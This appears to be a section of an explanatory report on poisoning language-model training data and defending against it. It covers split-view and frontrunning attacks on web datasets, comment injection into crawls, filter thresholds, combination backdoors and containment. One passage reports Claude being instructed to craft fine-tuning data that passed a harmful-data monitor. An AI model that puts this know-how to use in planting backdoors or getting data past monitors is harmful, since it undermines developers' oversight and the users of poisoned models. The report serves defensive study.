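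Exact replay does not help, since it reproduces the backdoor bit for bit. Donaghy and colleagues say their audit can reveal backdoors planted with undisclosed data, and otherwise lets an auditor be certain which data went into the model. They published the entire pretraining dataset for anyone to search, but a searcher would still have to recognize a few poisoned documents among 400 billion tokens.

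## Poisoned data that passes every integrity check

A training run can follow the operator's plan exactly and still produce a backdoored model if the planned data is poisoned. Hashes, attestation and replay check whether the run matched the plan, so they cannot show that the data was harmless.

### Unchanged, from a known source, and harmless

Training data can be unchanged since it was recorded, come from a known source, and be harmless to train on. These are separate properties, but evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence of another.

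A data manifest shows only that the data has not changed since the operator recorded the hashes. Its signature identifies who compiled the list, but not who wrote the documents.

A supplier can also sign the data itself. Anyone can then check that the holder of the supplier's private key approved exactly this data, which makes it harder for an attacker to pose as someone else or as thousands of people. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that Facebook reported removing around 6 billion fake accounts in 2019, and they argue that safe learning may require training only on signed data. But they warn that authentic users have reasons to submit misleading data. For example, a company that wants a recommendation system to favour its products could submit misleading data with a genuine signature.

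A laboratory's suppliers can poison its training data, just as users can poison a system that learns from them. Souly and colleagues point out that fine-tuning data often comes from external contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. A contractor who signs poisoned examples produces a valid signature, and so does anyone who signs them with the contractor's stolen key. The signature becomes useful once someone finds the poison, because it identifies whose other deliveries to inspect.

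A provenance record shows where each document in a dataset came from, who collected it and how they processed it. An operator can use it to treat sources differently, for instance by checking text more strictly if it comes from pages where anyone can post. The record is only as reliable as the people who keep it, and if the data passes through several organizations, all of them must contribute. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026), a survey of AI security, concludes that provenance systems need more coordination between institutions than current arrangements provide.

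| Record | Is the data unchanged? | Is the source known? | Is the data harmless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed data manifest | Yes, since the operator recorded the hashes | Only who compiled the list | No evidence |
| Supplier's signature on the data | Yes, since the supplier signed | Yes, if the key is secure | No evidence |
| Provenance record | Only if it includes hashes | Yes, if the record is reliable | No direct evidence, but it shows which sources need more scrutiny |

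### How poison gets into web data

An attacker can poison a laboratory's declared data without breaking into any system. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do this, only one of which hashes can stop.

Hashes can stop the method that exploits datasets listing web addresses, from which each user downloads the images. Domain names expire, and whoever buys an expired one can put new images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maintainer and its later users see different content. They estimated that $60 would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images with captions. In a local test, they replaced 1,000 of its images, or 0.00025%, and the resulting model gave a targeted image the wrong label 60% of the time.

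To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought expired domains listed in ten of them and logged the requests, without serving any images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs of real attacks on two datasets and found none.

Hashes prevent split-view poisoning if the maintainer recorded them before the images changed. The maintainers of six datasets added hashes after hearing about the attack. However, a strict check also rejects images with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The check would discard about 62% of the available images, although most of the changes were probably harmless because websites often resize or re-encode images.

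Hashes don't stop the other method, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning. The attacker edits a page shortly before a dataset's curator copies it. Wikipedia's volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but training datasets use snapshots of the site taken on a predictable schedule. If a snapshot includes a malicious edit, the edit stays there after volunteers repair the live page, and any later hash of the snapshot is computed from data that includes it.

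Carlini and colleagues estimated from records of past edits, without making any edits themselves, that an attacker could have got malicious changes to 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles into a snapshot. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%. These figures ignore Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing, which would make an attack of that size unlikely.

Curators could keep out more malicious edits by holding each snapshot for a day and applying the corrections that trusted moderators make in that time. Carlini and colleagues estimate that moderators revert about 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so about a fifth as many would remain after a day as after five minutes. A general crawl of the web has no such moderators and no trusted original version to compare with.

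Graf and colleagues studied one way into these general crawls, which is to post comments on other people's web pages. They estimated the chance that a comment reaches the training data by multiplying three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment is in the extracted text) × P(page passes the filters)

P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The study used about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, to estimate the probability that a page has comments. It used the filters from Dolma 3, an open training dataset. The comments were simulated, not posted, and the real chance of success may be lower because some sites block automated posting in ways that saved pages don't show. The study also examined text in automated advertisements, but none of it reached the training data because the crawler's plain text did not include it.

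At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the dataset. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting and compare it with the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' study. That comparison probably makes the attack look too easy, because the simulated comments averaged 37.5 words and the documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments would contain about a thirtieth as much poisoned text.

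### Why a filter has to catch nearly everything

The obvious defence against poison in the declared data is to screen the data before training, but this is hard when a backdoor needs only a small, fixed number of documents. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. Suppose an attacker gets P poisoned documents into the raw data and the developer wants at most 100 to remain. The filter then has to catch at least this share of them:

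r = 1 − 100/P

To leave only 100 poisoned documents, a filter must remove 60% of 250, 90% of 1,000 or 99% of 10,000. The true requirement may be higher, because nobody has shown that 100 documents are safe. An attacker who expects the filter to catch 90% of the poison can publish 2,500 documents instead of 250, which is still very few for the web. If a backdoor needed 0.1% of the corpus, the attacker would have to publish ten times an already enormous number of documents to get past the same filter.

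False alarms also matter because poison is rare. If documents average 1,000 tokens, a dataset of 260 billion tokens contains 260 million documents. Suppose 1,000 are poisoned, and a filter catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the clean ones. It flags 900 poisoned documents and about 260,000 clean ones, so about one flagged document in 290 is poisoned.

A developer can delete everything the filter flags and lose only 0.1% of the data. Reading all the flagged text to find out what the filter caught would take about 8,700 hours at two minutes per document. The developer might therefore delete most of the poison without learning that anyone had attacked, and would have no reason to look for the 100 poisoned documents that remained.

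The calculation assumes that every poisoned document is equally likely to be caught. But documents from one attacker may resemble each other, so a filter could catch almost all of them or almost none. The resemblance could also help an investigator use one confirmed example to find the others.

### Tests of screening

Developers filter web text heavily, but mainly for quality. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, pages with poisoned comments passed the filters 5.5% of the time and pages with natural comments 7.2%, a difference they did not consider significant. These filters judge whole documents, and a comment is often a small part of one. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or filtering them separately, and comparing saved copies of a page to find text that users added recently.

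Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training, which can remove poison by accident. When Graf and colleagues tested this, rewriting eliminated the signal from poison meant to produce gibberish, but about two thirds of the false claims in another kind of poison survived. These claims probably survived because they read like ordinary statements, which a faithful rewrite would keep.

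A developer could instead search the training text for the backdoor's behaviour, but that would not have worked in the *Winter Soldier* experiment, where the text contained neither the secret prompt nor the secret response. The poisoned text was still easy to spot because it looked like a string of unrelated words, and a standard quality classifier that Bouaziz and colleagues ran on it rated all of it as low quality. The experiment is therefore not evidence that such poison would get past an ordinary filter.

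Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested a monitor that was meant to catch harmful training data and was similar to those Anthropic uses in production. They told Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write fine-tuning data that would pass the monitor and make a small research model misaligned, meaning it would behave in harmful ways its developers did not want. Claude could practise against the monitor and succeeded when given enough attempts.

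The researchers deliberately made this test one-sided. An outside attacker could not normally practise against a laboratory's private monitor, and Balcells Obeso and colleagues say that such monitoring is one of several defences. The attack also produced general misbehaviour rather than a backdoor with a trigger. The test still shows that harmful data can pass a purpose-built monitor, and Anthropic can use the examples that got through to improve the monitor.

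### Examples that are harmful only in combination

Developers usually screen each document, or each batch from a supplier, separately. This can fail because the effect of some examples depends on the rest of the training data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned examples with little effect on their own can create a backdoor once a developer adds clean examples.

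In their main experiment, they fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the same model, instructed to answer only in German, had written the lists, and every request for a list contained the trigger. The lists contained no German. After training on these lists alone, the model never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, from requests without the trigger. The model now answered 72% of questions in German when the trigger was present, and none when it was absent. Training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

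Clarke and colleagues offer a possible explanation based on a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger always occur together, so these examples alone don't determine which of them the German goes with. Regularization, which favors small weights during training, links the German mostly to the task. Clean examples of the same task rule out the task as the cause, which leaves the trigger.

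A small calculation illustrates this. Let a be the weight that the model gives to the task and b the weight it gives to the trigger, and suppose the task is a signal three times as strong. To fit the poisoned examples, the model needs

3a + b = 1

The solution with the smallest a² + b² is a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. On an unrelated question that contains the trigger, only b counts, so the tendency to answer in German is only 0.1. Clean examples add the requirement that 3a = 0, which makes a = 0 and b = 1, so the trigger alone produces the full effect.

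The same pattern appeared in other tests. A small image classifier trained with the matching clean examples wrongly gave the attacker's label to 60.5% of the test images with the trigger, compared with 9.8% when trained without them. In an experiment on misalignment, the share of harmful answers under the trigger rose from 6.7% to 15.7%.

A developer who tested a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it was safe. It is unclear how often this would happen in practice because, apart from the image classifier, Clarke and colleagues studied only fine-tuning of fairly small models. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and in the German experiment it required a minimum number of poisoned examples.

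Screening can take the whole dataset into account. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), for example, describes a method that first predicts how a dataset will affect a model. The method then gives that prediction to a classifier, which judges whether training on many examples like a given one would contribute to misalignment.

### Finding the poison afterwards

An attacker who poisons the declared data leaves evidence, because the poisoned documents stay in the archive. If the plan fixes their order, the operator also knows when the model trained on each one. By contrast, a false gradient is lost in the sum unless the operator saved it, and if a worker substitutes its examples, the archive contains the clean originals rather than the text the worker used.

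If someone discovers a trigger a year after a model's release, the operator can search the archive for it, trace the matching documents to their source and inspect everything else from that source. Other developers who used the same dataset can look for the same hashes. Carlini and colleagues propose public logs of what datasets contain, similar to the logs that expose wrongly issued website certificates. A maintainer could then no longer give different users different versions without anyone noticing. But Graf and colleagues point out that developers who publish their data sources and filtering tools also show attackers what their poison has to get through.

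A text search is less useful if nobody knows the trigger, or if the poisoned text does not contain it. An investigator then has to work backwards from the model's behaviour. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) examines one way to do this, by comparing the gradients of training examples with the gradients of the model's harmful outputs. An example is suspect if training on it would move the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the harmful output. The study looks at models that became broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure computer code. Searching a pretraining corpus for a few hundred poisoned documents would be a far larger task.

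Deleting the poisoned documents protects the next model but does not repair the current one. Returning to a checkpoint from before the first poisoned document would mean repeating almost all of the training, because if 250 such documents are scattered at random, the first appears, on average, after only 0.4% of the run.

Further training on clean data takes much less compute, and it weakens some backdoors. Graf and colleagues found that it also weakened a poison that made models favour one of two competing companies. With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the attacker's choice 19.0 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After clean fine-tuning, the difference was 2.6 points. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

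Those results are encouraging, but Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend for backdoors in agents, where larger models were more vulnerable after clean training. The results may differ because the poison in Graf and colleagues' experiments affected answers to ordinary questions, which clean fine-tuning can change directly, whereas clean data does not contain a backdoor's trigger.

### Limiting what a backdoored model can do

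If a backdoor survives all of this, the operator can still limit the harm by restricting what the model can do. These limits work the same way whether the attacker falsified gradients, substituted examples or poisoned the declared data. They matter most for agents, because an agent can act on a trigger before anyone reads its output.

Some controls can limit the harm from a backdoor even if the operator doesn't know it exists. Suppose a backdoored agent encounters its trigger and issues a command to delete a user's files. If the agent runs in a sandbox, which restricts what it can reach, the command might delete only temporary copies. A separate program could also check each command and block dangerous ones, or the system could ask a person to approve any deletion.

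Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sandboxing, classifiers that block actions, and reviews of proposed code changes among the company's safeguards. The report covers misaligned models in general and rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low. That rating is Anthropic's assessment of its own models, and it also depends on evidence other than these safeguards.

Containment works less well against harmful actions that the agent is allowed to take. A coding agent has to be able to edit code, so a sandbox won't prevent it from adding a subtle security flaw to a file it was asked to change. A reviewer has to notice the flaw. The developer's controls also don't protect people who download a model's weights and run it on their own computers. They need to set up similar restrictions themselves.
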